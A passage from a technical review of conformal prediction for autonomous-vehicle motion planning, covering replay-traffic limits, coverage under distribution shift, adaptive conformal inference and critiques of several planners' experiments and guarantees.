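An engineer could control that share by fixing an approval rule before calibration, such as requiring a predicted margin of at least 1 metre, and calibrating only on sessions that pass it. More complicated rules need special methods. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) tested such a method on intensive-care patients whom an optimiser had selected by their predicted length of stay. Ordinary conformal prediction was overconfident for these patients, while the corrected method achieved the target coverage.

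### Replanning with the safety margin

Chang and Ahmed also simulated 50 scenarios from 30 sessions, with the vehicle replanning continuously. The vehicle kept the plan PDM-Closed chose if that plan's predicted margin was at least zero. Otherwise, it switched to the best-scoring alternative that met this condition, or kept the original plan if none did.

The vehicle kept the original choice at 93.2% of the 5,409 planning moments. The smallest clearance in a scenario averaged 1.24 metres, compared with 1.22 metres for PDM-Closed alone, and the overall driving score fell from 0.944 to 0.940. The confidence intervals for the clearance differences generally included zero, so the test provides no good evidence of safer driving.

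The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this simulation, because the rule used the predicted margin without the correction. Chang and Ahmed say that a guarantee for continuous replanning would require calibrating the complete driving policy on separate sessions. Each calibration run would have to include the effects of the vehicle's earlier choices.

### Clearance from traffic that cannot respond

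In both tests, the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle did. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that people drove the recording vehicles manually for all 1,282 hours of nuPlan. The surrounding traffic was therefore responding to a human driver, whose path often differed from the one the planner selected.

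Suppose the human driver continued at 10 m/s, but the planner selects a trajectory that brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds. The automated vehicle ends up 16 metres behind the human driver's position. In the replay, a car that was following with a 12-metre gap would drive through the automated vehicle, although a real driver would almost certainly have braked. The replay can also make the plan look safer than it is. An oncoming driver who waited for the human driver to pass might turn left across the road if the automated vehicle slowed down, but the recorded driver will keep waiting.

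The study therefore measures the clearance the selected plan would have had if nobody had responded to it. The theorem is valid for that clearance, but it applies to clearance on the road only if the plan wouldn't have changed what others did. Because the plan lasts four seconds, there is a limit to how far the situation without responses can diverge from the real one, but the braking example shows that the difference can still matter. The few false certificates may include collisions that a real driver would have prevented, and some of the valid ones may depend on a driver waiting when a real one would not have.

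Unresponsive traffic can have a large effect. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which it caused the vast majority of interventions in simulation, for example when replayed vehicles ran into the automated one. Dauner and colleagues found that repeating the human driver's own route scored 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic but only 80 when the other vehicles followed the intelligent driver model. *CaRL* (2025) reports almost the same fall, with the collision score for the human route dropping from 98.8 to 85.6. PDM-Closed, however, scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. This is somewhat reassuring, although PDM-Closed builds trajectories with the same driver model that controls the reactive vehicles.

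In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) make a more demanding test possible by replacing the formula-driven vehicles in nuPlan with learned ones that react to the automated vehicle. They report more realistic and varied behaviour. Calibrating clearance in this simulator would account for how other drivers respond to the selected plan, but the certificate's validity would then depend on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

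## When traffic differs from the calibration data

A company might calibrate its prediction sets on recordings from one city in summer and then use them in another city in winter. The rank argument no longer applies, because merges in the second city are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. Coverage can then fall well below 90%, even if the company's vehicles don't affect how others drive.

### The same drivers in a different mix

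Suppose 95% of the drivers in the calibration data are ordinary and 5% are aggressive. Aggressive drivers are harder to predict, so the intervals contain the arrival times of 92% of the ordinary drivers but only 52% of the aggressive ones. Overall coverage is exactly on target:

$$0.95\times 0.92+0.05\times 0.52=0.90.$$

In a city where 30% of drivers are aggressive, the same intervals give

$$0.70\times 0.92+0.30\times 0.52=0.80.$$

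The miss rate has doubled because the mix of driver types has changed. Drivers of each type behave as before, and the predictor is equally accurate for each type in both cities.

In a more extreme case, Long and colleagues calibrated only on nuScenes vehicles that drove straight, and the sets contained 66.9% of the vehicles that turned. A shift can also raise coverage. In Zhang and Alanwar's test, a threshold from slow traffic covered 99.8% of fast vehicles. The direction of the change depends on whether the errors become larger or smaller, which the calibration data alone can't show.

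Only the calibration data have to match the traffic in use. The predictor's training data can come from elsewhere, because calibration makes the sets larger if the forecasts are poor. Zhang and Alanwar trained predictors on pedestrian recordings from four scenes, calibrated them on half of a fifth scene and tested them on the other half. Coverage averaged 90.9% over the five choices of held-out scene, with a target of 90%. The calibration and test cases came from the same scene, so the ordinary guarantee already applied, although Zhang and Alanwar present the result as robustness to distribution shift. A company that moves to a new city can therefore keep its predictor if it records enough local traffic to recalibrate.

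### How far coverage can fall

The *total variation distance* limits the loss when the company doesn't recalibrate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration cases and $Q$ that of the new case. For any given calibration set, "the outcome lies in the prediction set" is one such event, so its probability under $Q$ is lower than under $P$ by at most this distance. Averaging over calibration sets gives

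$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

In the example, the share of aggressive drivers rises by 25 percentage points and nothing else changes, so the distance is at most 0.25. The bound therefore guarantees at least 65% coverage, well below the actual 80%. It is this low because it holds even if the extra aggressive drivers are never covered and the ordinary drivers they replace always were. Coverage for this quarter of the traffic actually falls by only 40 points, from 92% to 52%, which lowers overall coverage by 10 points.

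An engineer can tighten the bound by comparing only the nonconformity scores, because coverage depends only on them. Different buildings or more red cars in the new city matter only if they affect the prediction errors. In the example, the distance between the score distributions must be at least 0.10, because coverage changes by that much. If the distance is exactly 0.10, the bound equals the true coverage of 80%.

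The bound subtracts the distance, so even a small shift can undermine a strict target. With a target of 99.9% and a distance of 0.01, the guarantee falls to 98.9%, which allows eleven times as many misses.

### Recordings that change over time

This simple bound assumes that all the calibration cases follow one distribution. Recordings collected over several years may not, because speed limits, vehicles and habits change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on one another. It measures how much the scores' joint distribution changes when the new case swaps places with each calibration case in turn:

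$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+w_1+\dots+w_n}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of all $n+1$ cases, $Z^i$ is the same sequence after the swap, and $R$ gives the scores. The engineer chooses the weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. Ordinary conformal prediction sets them all to 1.

For the driver mix, this bound is weaker than the simple one. If the cases are independent, swapping two that are a distance $d$ apart can change the sequence by a distance of up to $2d-d^2$, because the swap affects two positions. For $d=0.25$, that is 0.44, so the bound guarantees only about 46% coverage, compared with 65% from the simple bound.

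The new bound is much stronger when the recordings differ slightly from one another. Suppose they alternate between mornings, when 51% of drivers yield, and evenings, when 49% do. With enough recordings, a statistician could detect the alternation, so the sequence as a whole is far from exchangeable. But swapping any two cases hardly changes the sequence's distribution, so the bound limits the loss of coverage to 4 percentage points.

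An engineer can use the weights to rely more on recent traffic, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest. If each case has 99% of the weight of the next one, and a new speed limit took effect 300 cases ago, coverage falls by at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percentage points, however different the earlier traffic was. But the weighting makes the effective calibration set smaller. The calibration weights add up to less than 99, so the new case, with its weight of 1, always accounts for more than 1% of the total. The method counts the new case's unknown score as infinite, so a 99% target would give an infinite threshold, however many years of recordings the engineer had.

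Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, ordinary full conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes and the weighted version covered 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data into random order, the ordinary version covered 89.9%, so changes over time had caused the shortfall. When they also gave recent data more weight in training the predictor, the weighted version covered 89.3%, with narrower intervals than the ordinary version.

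These weights depend on a case's position in the sequence, so they help less after a move to a new city, where the most recent calibration case may be no more relevant than the oldest.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the engineer knows how the mix of drivers has changed, the weights can correct for it directly. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by how much more common its observation $x$ is in use than in the calibration data:

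$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

In the example, each ordinary driver gets a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and each aggressive driver gets 0.30/0.05, which is 6. In a calibration set of 950 ordinary and 50 aggressive drivers, the ordinary drivers then have a total weight of 700 and the aggressive drivers 300, the same proportions as in the new city.

The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new driver's own weight, again with an infinite score. For an aggressive driver, the total is 1,006, so the cases at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 905.4. The large errors of aggressive drivers now count for 30% of the calibration weight instead of 5%, which raises the threshold and restores the 90% guarantee.

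Relying heavily on 50 drivers makes the threshold less stable. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective number of cases with a common approximation, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives about 432, less than half the actual 1,000.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" reports a test on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after a deliberate change in the mix of test conditions. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more from one random split to the next.

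The correction works only if the driver types are observable. Suppose the system records only speed and position, and aggressive and ordinary drivers look the same in those measurements until an aggressive driver refuses to yield. Every observation is then equally common in both cities, so all the weights are 1 and coverage stays at 80%.

The engineer must also know how common each observation is. With two driver types, the engineer can count them. With continuous measurements of speeds and gaps, engineers usually train a classifier to distinguish observations from the two cities and derive the weights from its probabilities. Tibshirani and colleagues note that accurate weights may require many observations from the new setting, though not their outcomes. Not needing outcomes is a great advantage in medicine, where an outcome may take years. In traffic, the outcome follows within seconds,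 so a company that can record observations in the new city can usually record outcomes too and recalibrate.

Drivers of each type must also behave as they did in the recordings. If aggressive drivers in the new city leave shorter gaps, the weights will correct for how many of them there are, but not for the change in the model's prediction errors. The weights also can't help with situations missing from the calibration data. If none of the recordings contain snow, there are no snowy cases to give more weight to.

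When drivers fall into two observable types, a separate threshold for each type is simpler than weighting. Using the 46th smallest of the 50 scores from aggressive drivers as their threshold gives 90% coverage for them whatever their share of the traffic, whereas the weighted threshold guarantees 90% only on average over the new mix. Weighting is more useful when the observations don't fall into a few clear groups.

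If the engineer can label the types in recordings but not on the road, they can use the larger threshold for everyone. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a worst-case method in a classification task with 26 groups in unknown proportions. The method reached the target coverage in every test environment but covered far more cases than necessary. Ordinary conformal prediction missed the target in some environments, while three methods that adapt to the mix of groups reached it in all of them.

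### Enlarging the sets to cover a range of distributions

To use robust conformal prediction, an engineer needs a limit on how much the traffic has changed but doesn't need to know what changed. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep almost exactly the target coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original one. They measure distance with *f*-divergences, a family that includes total variation.

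For total variation, the correction follows from the earlier bound. A threshold with 95% coverage in the calibration traffic has at least 90% coverage in any traffic within a distance of 0.05. To guarantee coverage of $1-\varepsilon$ in any traffic within a distance of $r$, the engineer must aim for $1-\varepsilon+r$ in the calibration traffic, plus a small allowance for the finite calibration set. If $r$ is as large as $\varepsilon$, the target reaches 100% and the prediction sets become unbounded.

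The driver mix has a distance of up to 0.25, so the target would be 115%. Even the smallest possible distance between the scores, 0.10, would raise it to 100%. A finite threshold would be enough for the new city, but the method has to protect against every distribution within that distance, including one in which many drivers do something nobody has recorded.

The *∞-Wasserstein distance* is the largest difference between matching quantiles of the two score distributions, so it measures how far the scores move rather than how many of them change. If rain increases every quantile of the arrival-time error by at most 0.4 seconds, the engineer can raise the threshold from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds and keep the guarantee. This correction works well when a shift makes every driver slightly less predictable. If the mix of drivers changes, the correction may be several seconds, because some quantiles jump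 from the small errors of ordinary drivers to the large errors of aggressive ones.

A third measure, the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*, allows a small share of scores to change arbitrarily and the rest to move a limited amount. Suppose the engineer allows 3% of scores to change arbitrarily and the rest to move by up to 0.4 seconds. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 932nd smallest score plus 0.4 seconds.

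Such corrections can be large. In Long and colleagues' test with turning vehicles, correcting for the shift raised coverage to 90.5% but required a circle with a radius of about 30 metres instead of about 20.

### Synthetic calibration data for the current traffic

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the correction by generating calibration data for the conditions the vehicle is in. They describe these conditions with a *nuisance parameter*, a measurable quantity such as traffic density or visibility. The method has four steps:

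1. Record traffic under several conditions and use the predictor's errors to train a conditional diffusion model. This model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result resembles real errors under a given condition.
2. Measure the nuisance parameter on the road and generate several hundred sets of errors for that value.
3. Divide each error by its typical size and take the largest in each set as the score, then find the threshold as usual.
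4. Enlarge the threshold to allow for the difference between generated and real errors, and plan around the resulting regions with MPC.

The distance in the last step is now between real and generated errors under the same conditions, rather than between two kinds of traffic. It should be small if the model is good. The model could generate whole trajectories instead, but generating errors is faster.

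Each score covers every road user, forecast time and target time together, so one correction is enough for the whole drive. The distance also has to account for any dependence between errors that the model leaves out. Large errors tend to occur at several steps in a row. If the model draws the error at each step separately, the largest error in a generated set will tend to be too large, which makes the regions larger than necessary.

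Rahaman and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the distance. The first compares generated scores with scores from a few real trajectories recorded under the same conditions. The second measures how accurately the diffusion model predicts the noise it has to remove, using a small set of held-out errors, and calculates an upper limit on the distance from that accuracy. If no data exist for the current conditions, they pool data from the most similar conditions available.

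The second estimate limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that the errors move, but the correction in the experiments uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance that any error moves. If 1% of the errors move by 3 metres and the rest stay the same, the first distance is 0.3 metres and the second can be 3 metres. The estimate therefore justifies the correction only if something else restricts rare, large changes. A Lévy–Prokhorov correction would avoid this problem because it allows a small share of the errors to move any distance, and the 2-Wasserstein distance limits that share. For example, if the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres, at most 4% of the errors can move by more than half a metre.

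### Tests in ten simulated environments

The experiments used the ORCA simulator, with one automated vehicle and two simulated road users in a two-lane corridor. No human drivers took part. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments by slightly raising the road users' speeds and moving their destinations sideways in ten equal steps. They trained the diffusion model on every second environment and tested it on the other five. The nuisance parameter was the road users' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

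They compared four planners with a 90% target. The first was the 2023 planner of Lindemann and colleagues, which used calibration data from a single environment. The second used generated data without a correction, and the other two each added a correction based on one of the two distance estimates.

With open-loop planning, the 2023 planner often violated the safety distance, and the planner without a correction also had violations. Replanning during the drive reduced collisions for both, even where coverage was poor. The two corrected planners reached 90% coverage in all ten environments and were almost always safe. The uncorrected planner's violations show that generated data can look realistic and still give regions that are too small.

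The generated errors were closest to the real ones when the nuisance parameter matched the environment. This supports the method, but the test was favourable to it. Four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the model had trained on, and the fifth was only one step outside the range. Sideways speeds also hardly overlapped between environments, so a brief measurement was almost enough to identify the environment. Traffic density would reveal much less about how aggressive drivers in a new city are.

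Computing time is another concern. Solving the planning problem took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed below half a second with 500 to 1,000 samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider anything up to one second fast enough for real-time use. However, the simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, and a car on a motorway at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres in half a second.

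As with the 2023 planner, the guarantee requires a solution at every step. It also requires conditions to stay the same throughout the drive. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes during a drive, and changes the vehicle itself causes, to future work.

### Can anyone know the distance in advance?

Robust methods assume that traffic changes by no more than a stated amount, instead of assuming that it stays the same. One objection is that nobody can know the right limit for traffic the vehicle has yet to encounter. If the engineer allows for errors growing by 0.4 seconds and they grow by 0.8 seconds, the guarantee no longer holds.

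Rahaman and colleagues accept that the distance cannot be known without prior knowledge. They mention that an engineer could treat it as an adjustable safety margin, as in robust control, but they prefer to estimate it from data. This is reasonable for conditions similar to recorded ones. For a new city, though, it requires assuming that recordings with a similar nuisance parameter also have similar prediction errors, and drivers in two cities with equally dense traffic may merge very differently.

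Even with a few real trajectories from the new conditions, the estimate of the ∞-Wasserstein distance is uncertain, because it depends on the most extreme errors, which those trajectories probably won't include. An engineer could also calibrate on the trajectories directly. Nine are enough for a finite 90% threshold, and the guarantee then doesn't depend on the distance. With only nine, the regions would depend on the single largest score, so generated data may still give smaller and more stable regions.

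Long and colleagues list the same sources for the allowance: prior knowledge, extra validation data, or a parameter that the engineer varies to study the effect of different shifts. Varying a parameter supports a conditional statement, such as "coverage is at least 90% if no quantile of the error grows by more than 0.4 seconds", but gives no guarantee for the actual traffic. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new traffic is nothing like the old.

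Recording what happens in the new city can at least reveal the problem. Suppose the company investigates whenever its intervals miss 16 or more arrivals in 100 independent merges. If coverage is still 90%, this rule causes a false alarm only 4% of the time, and if coverage has fallen to 80%, it detects the drop 87% of the time. But by then the vehicles have completed 100 merges with intervals that were too narrow. Online methods begin correcting the intervals after the first misses.

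## Adjusting the sets during the drive

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a way to correct prediction sets while the data are changing. Adaptive conformal inference works during the drive, whereas robust sets, such as those of Rahaman and colleagues, need a limit on the shift before the drive starts, and Binny and Dixit recalibrate between deployments. It enlarges the next set after a miss and shrinks it slightly after a hit, like the Rolling Risk Control method that Muthali and colleagues applied to control bounds.

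The method replaces the fixed miscoverage rate with a working rate $\varepsilon_t$, which usually starts at the target ε. After each outcome, it updates this rate:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome was outside the set and 0 if it was inside. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the rate stays level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

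Suppose a vehicle forecasts another car's position one step ahead and has stored 99 errors from earlier forecasts. The 90th, 95th, 98th and 99th smallest errors are 0.30, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.60 metres.

| Step | Working rate | Rank used | Radius (m) | Actual error (m) | Outcome | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 95 | 0.38 | 0.45 | miss | 0.010 |
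| 3 | 0.010 | 99 | 0.60 | 0.40 | hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99 | 0.60 | 0.20 | hit | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98 | 0.50 | 0.10 | hit | 0.025 |

The two misses doubled the radius. If the third error had been 0.70 metres, the working rate would have fallen to −0.035. Gibbs and Candès make the set unbounded whenever the rate is negative, and with only 99 stored errors, the usual rank rule makes it unbounded at any rate below 0.01. The next nine sets would therefore have been unbounded.

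### A guarantee for any sequence of outcomes

These unbounded sets are essential to the proof. An unbounded set can't miss, so a negative working rate can only rise. A single update changes the rate by less than γ, so it never falls below −γ. By the same argument at the other end, where the sets are empty, it never exceeds 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_{T+1}}{\gamma T},$$

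and the limits on the working rate then give

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{miss}_t-\varepsilon\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max\{\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about the drivers or the predictor, so the bound holds even if traffic changes at every step. But with $\varepsilon_1=0.1$ and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.91 after 100 steps, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1 when it should be near 0.1. After 10,000 steps the bound is 0.0091, so the miss rate is between about 9% and 11%. At ten steps per second, 100 steps is about the length of a merge and 10,000 steps is about 17 minutes of driving.

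The bound is tighter on too many misses than on too few. Since the working rate starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 11. At most 21 of the first 100 steps can therefore be misses, but these could include all of the first 12.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. With γ at 0.1, the bound after 100 steps is 0.10, but two misses in a row at the start make the set unbounded. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. In a simplified model of changing data, they showed that the best step size grows with the square root of the speed of change, but an engineer usually doesn't know that speed.

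They tested the method on daily stock volatility and on county vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election. With a fixed rate, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. It varied more than that when they stopped dividing the errors by the forecast volatility. The online correction works best when the scores change little, so an engineer should still scale position errors by their typical size in each situation.

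### Misses in the dangerous seconds

The long-run average doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A useless method could output the whole road nine times and an empty set the tenth time, regardless of traffic, and still have exactly 90% coverage.

Adaptive conformal inference responds to a change in traffic only after misses have occurred. Suppose a vehicle follows a steady car for 20 seconds, at ten steps per second and with γ at 0.01. If all 200 outcomes are hits, the working rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If another car then cuts in, the first set for the new situation targets 70% coverage instead of 90%. Returning the rate to 0.1 would take about 22 misses in a row, or more than two seconds. If the stored prediction errors all come from the quiet stretch, the sets will be smaller still.

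Gibbs and Candès describe the same problem more generally, saying that misses make further misses more likely if the environment stays highly variable for a long time and the method adapts imperfectly. In the average over a long drive, hits on empty road can offset the extra misses during merges.

Feedback on forecasts several seconds ahead also arrives late. At ten steps per second, the vehicle can check a five-second forecast only 50 steps later, after making 50 more forecasts without that result. Gibbs and Candès left delayed outcomes as an open problem.

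Later methods extend the guarantee to forecasts several steps ahead. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online*, uses a separate working rate for each number of steps ahead, so an engineer can also choose a different target and step size for each. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, account for the dependence between errors at different steps. They prove long-run coverage for every forecast length and give a bound on the shortfall that depends on that length. Feedback is still delayed under both methods. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on electricity demand did not systematically examine how the delay affects adaptation.

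### A planner that calibrates on the current drive

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues brought the method into a planner in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. Unlike the 2023 planner of Lindemann and colleagues, theirs needs no collection of earlier trajectories. It takes its errors from the current drive and also allows other road users to respond to the vehicle. At each step, the planner does the following:

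1. Observe everyone's position and forecast the next $H$ positions.
2. For each number of steps τ, compare the current position with the forecast made τ steps ago. This gives the newest error for that forecast length.
3. Update the working rate for τ and use it to choose a radius $C^\tau$ from the recent errors.
4. Solve the MPC problem with the same kind of margin as the 2023 planner, $L\,C^\tau$.

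The step-2 error concerns an old forecast, whereas the planner needs a radius for the new one. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors don't follow the same distribution but consider the old one a good guide. Their theorem uses only the one-step forecasts, for which the next observation gives immediate feedback. If the optimisation has a solution at every step, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe at step }t+1)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

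This is much weaker than the 2023 guarantee, which limits the chance of any violation during a drive to ε. If a planner runs 20 times a second with ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, the theorem allows an average of 66 unsafe steps, or 3.3 seconds, in a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps. Dixit and colleagues set out to make every step safe with probability 1 − ε, but the theorem guarantees this only on average over time.

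A planner can't use unbounded sets, so the method caps the radius at the largest error physically possible in one step. If that limit is correct, the capped set still contains every possible position and the proof is unaffected. The method also keeps the working rate between 0 and 1, which can invalidate the proof. A negative rate ensures that enough hits follow a run of misses. If the planner resets the rate to zero instead, one hit makes it positive again and another miss can follow. In the worst case, every second step could be a miss, even with a target miss rate of 10%.

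### Frisbees and recorded pedestrians

Dixit and colleagues first forecast the chaotic motion of a double pendulum. The sets grew where the predictor did badly and shrank where it did well. The target miss rate was 10%, but the one-step miss rates for the four coordinates were between 0.9% and 2.4%, so the sets were larger than necessary. The run may have been too short for the average miss rate to approach the target.

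The planning test simulated a drone with a frisbee flying towards it. The planner looked ten time steps ahead and ran ten step sizes at once, from 0.0008 to 0.13, giving more weight to those that had recently worked well. The comparison included two other ways to measure uncertainty: a bootstrap method that resamples past errors and a filter that assumes Gaussian errors. Each row below summarises 1,000 simulations. The paper gives no unit for the distances.

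| Method | ε | Planner found a solution | Avoided the frisbee, if solved | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 0.025 | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 0.025 | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.025 | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.05 | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Bootstrap | 0.05 | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.05 | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

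Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone avoided the frisbee without keeping so far away. But the theorem requires a solution at every step, and the adaptive planner failed to find one in 16% to 19% of the simulations. If those runs count as failures, its success rate at ε = 0.025 was 83%, compared with 97% for the Gaussian filter. The researchers attribute the failures to sudden changes in the size of the sets when the step size is too large, and suggest using backup controllers. A frisbee has no intentions and doesn't react to the drone, so the test can't show how well the planner would handle human drivers.

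In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same regions around recorded pedestrians. Their planner blocks any action that could lead into a region. They state that every region contains the pedestrian with the target probability at every forecast length, but the theorem they cite supports this only as a long-run average for one-step forecasts.

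Their worked example also shows that changes in the working rate may have little effect on the radius. With ε at 0.05, a step size of 0.0008 and the last 30 errors, a hit raises the rate from 0.0495 to 0.04954, and the radius is still the largest of the 30 errors. It would take 23 misses in a row to change the rank, so almost all of the adaptation comes from new errors replacing old ones.

### Online calibration on recorded vehicles

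Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, tested online calibration on recorded vehicles in Miami and Pittsburgh, from the Argoverse 1 dataset. They made forecasts but didn't connect them to a planner. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its uncertainty on similarity to the training data, gives each forecast a spread σ. The prediction interval extends $q_t\sigma$ to either side, and the factor $q_t$ changes after every forecast:

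$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta\,(\bar m-\varepsilon).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average miss rate so far, and η is a step size that depends on the largest score. This rule adjusts the width directly instead of the working rate. It responds more slowly than the rule of Gibbs and Candès because one new miss hardly affects an average over thousands of forecasts.

The following table shows the coverage of four predictors on 39,472 test sequences, with a target of 90%. The middle column shows results for SPCI, an alternative method that trains a model to forecast the right factor.

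| Predictor | Without calibration | SPCI | Online calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Online calibration improved coverage for every predictor, but the miss rates were still between 17% and 28%, above the 10% target. The factor grows while the average miss rate is above the target, so the steps were probably too small for it to grow enough during the test.

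Huang and colleagues tried ordinary split conformal prediction with LaneGCN and got only 40.2% coverage, which they take as evidence that the online method handles distribution shift better. Coverage was 49.7% without calibration, so the split procedure must have made the intervals narrower. If a shift alone caused the fall from 90% to 40%, the score distributions would have to differ by a total variation distance of about 0.5, which would be surprising for recordings from the same dataset. A mismatch between how the experiment calculated scores in calibration and how it counted coverage in testing could also explain the fall, so the comparison is weak evidence for online updates.

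### Adapting only after a test

Liang and colleagues, whose robot could lower its confidence level to get through a narrow passage, use online updates only when the old calibration data seem out of date. Their planner collects a first batch of errors and compares its distribution with that of the calibration errors. If a statistical test finds a difference, the planner stops using the calibration data and multiplies a scale factor by

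$$e^{\kappa(\text{miss}_t-\varepsilon)}$$

after each outcome. With κ at 0.05 and ε at 0.1, a miss increases the factor by 4.6% and a hit reduces it by 0.5%.

The test can easily miss a harmful shift. With a batch of 30 independent errors and a large calibration set, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions must be about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example with more aggressive drivers, coverage fell from 90% to 80%. A gap of only 0.10 is enough to produce that drop, so the planner would usually have kept its old thresholds.

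The guarantee also requires more assumptions than Gibbs and Candès's does. A larger factor must always make a miss less likely, some factor within the allowed range must achieve the target, and outcomes far apart in time must be nearly independent. Under these assumptions, the average miss rate stays close to ε if κ is small. The first assumption could fail if other drivers respond to the extra caution by behaving less predictably.

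To avoid getting stuck, the planner allows lower confidence for later positions. If the confidence falls evenly from 99% now to 80% after 50 steps, it is 89.5% at step 25. The robot replans after each movement, so by the time it reaches a later position, it normally has newer forecasts and higher confidence. In a simulation with three moving obstacles, this planner kept its confidence high, while a version without adaptive regions collided. Liang and colleagues show individual runs but no coverage or collision rates, and none of the obstacles represented a human driver.

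### Switching to a fallback controller

A planner can also stop using the predictor when a situation is unfamiliar. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a planner that uses ten small networks to forecast a pedestrian's motion from the same observations. If the networks disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the planner ignores their forecasts and avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second. It can do this before a forecast proves wrong, whereas adaptive conformal inference enlarges its sets only after misses.

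Calibration sets the false-alarm rate. The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 disagreement scores from normal pedestrians, so a new normal case exceeds it about 4% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee that the planner will detect abnormal behaviour. Ten networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong forecast, especially if an aggressive driver looks like an ordinary one until the last moment.

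Contreras and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In half the simulations, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In the other half, the pedestrian left the path after 1.3 seconds and ran at the car to force a collision. The system raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 normal checks (4.4%) and detected 210 of 230 abnormal ones (91.3%). All the missed detections occurred in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction.

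With the switching planner, the car never hit the pedestrian, while the 2023 planner of Lindemann and colleagues failed to avoid collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car. When the pedestrian behaved normally, both planners got past in 60% of runs. A planner that always used the reachable set was safe but consistently failed to reach its goal. The switching planner was tested in only ten forced-collision runs, so its true collision rate in such runs could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

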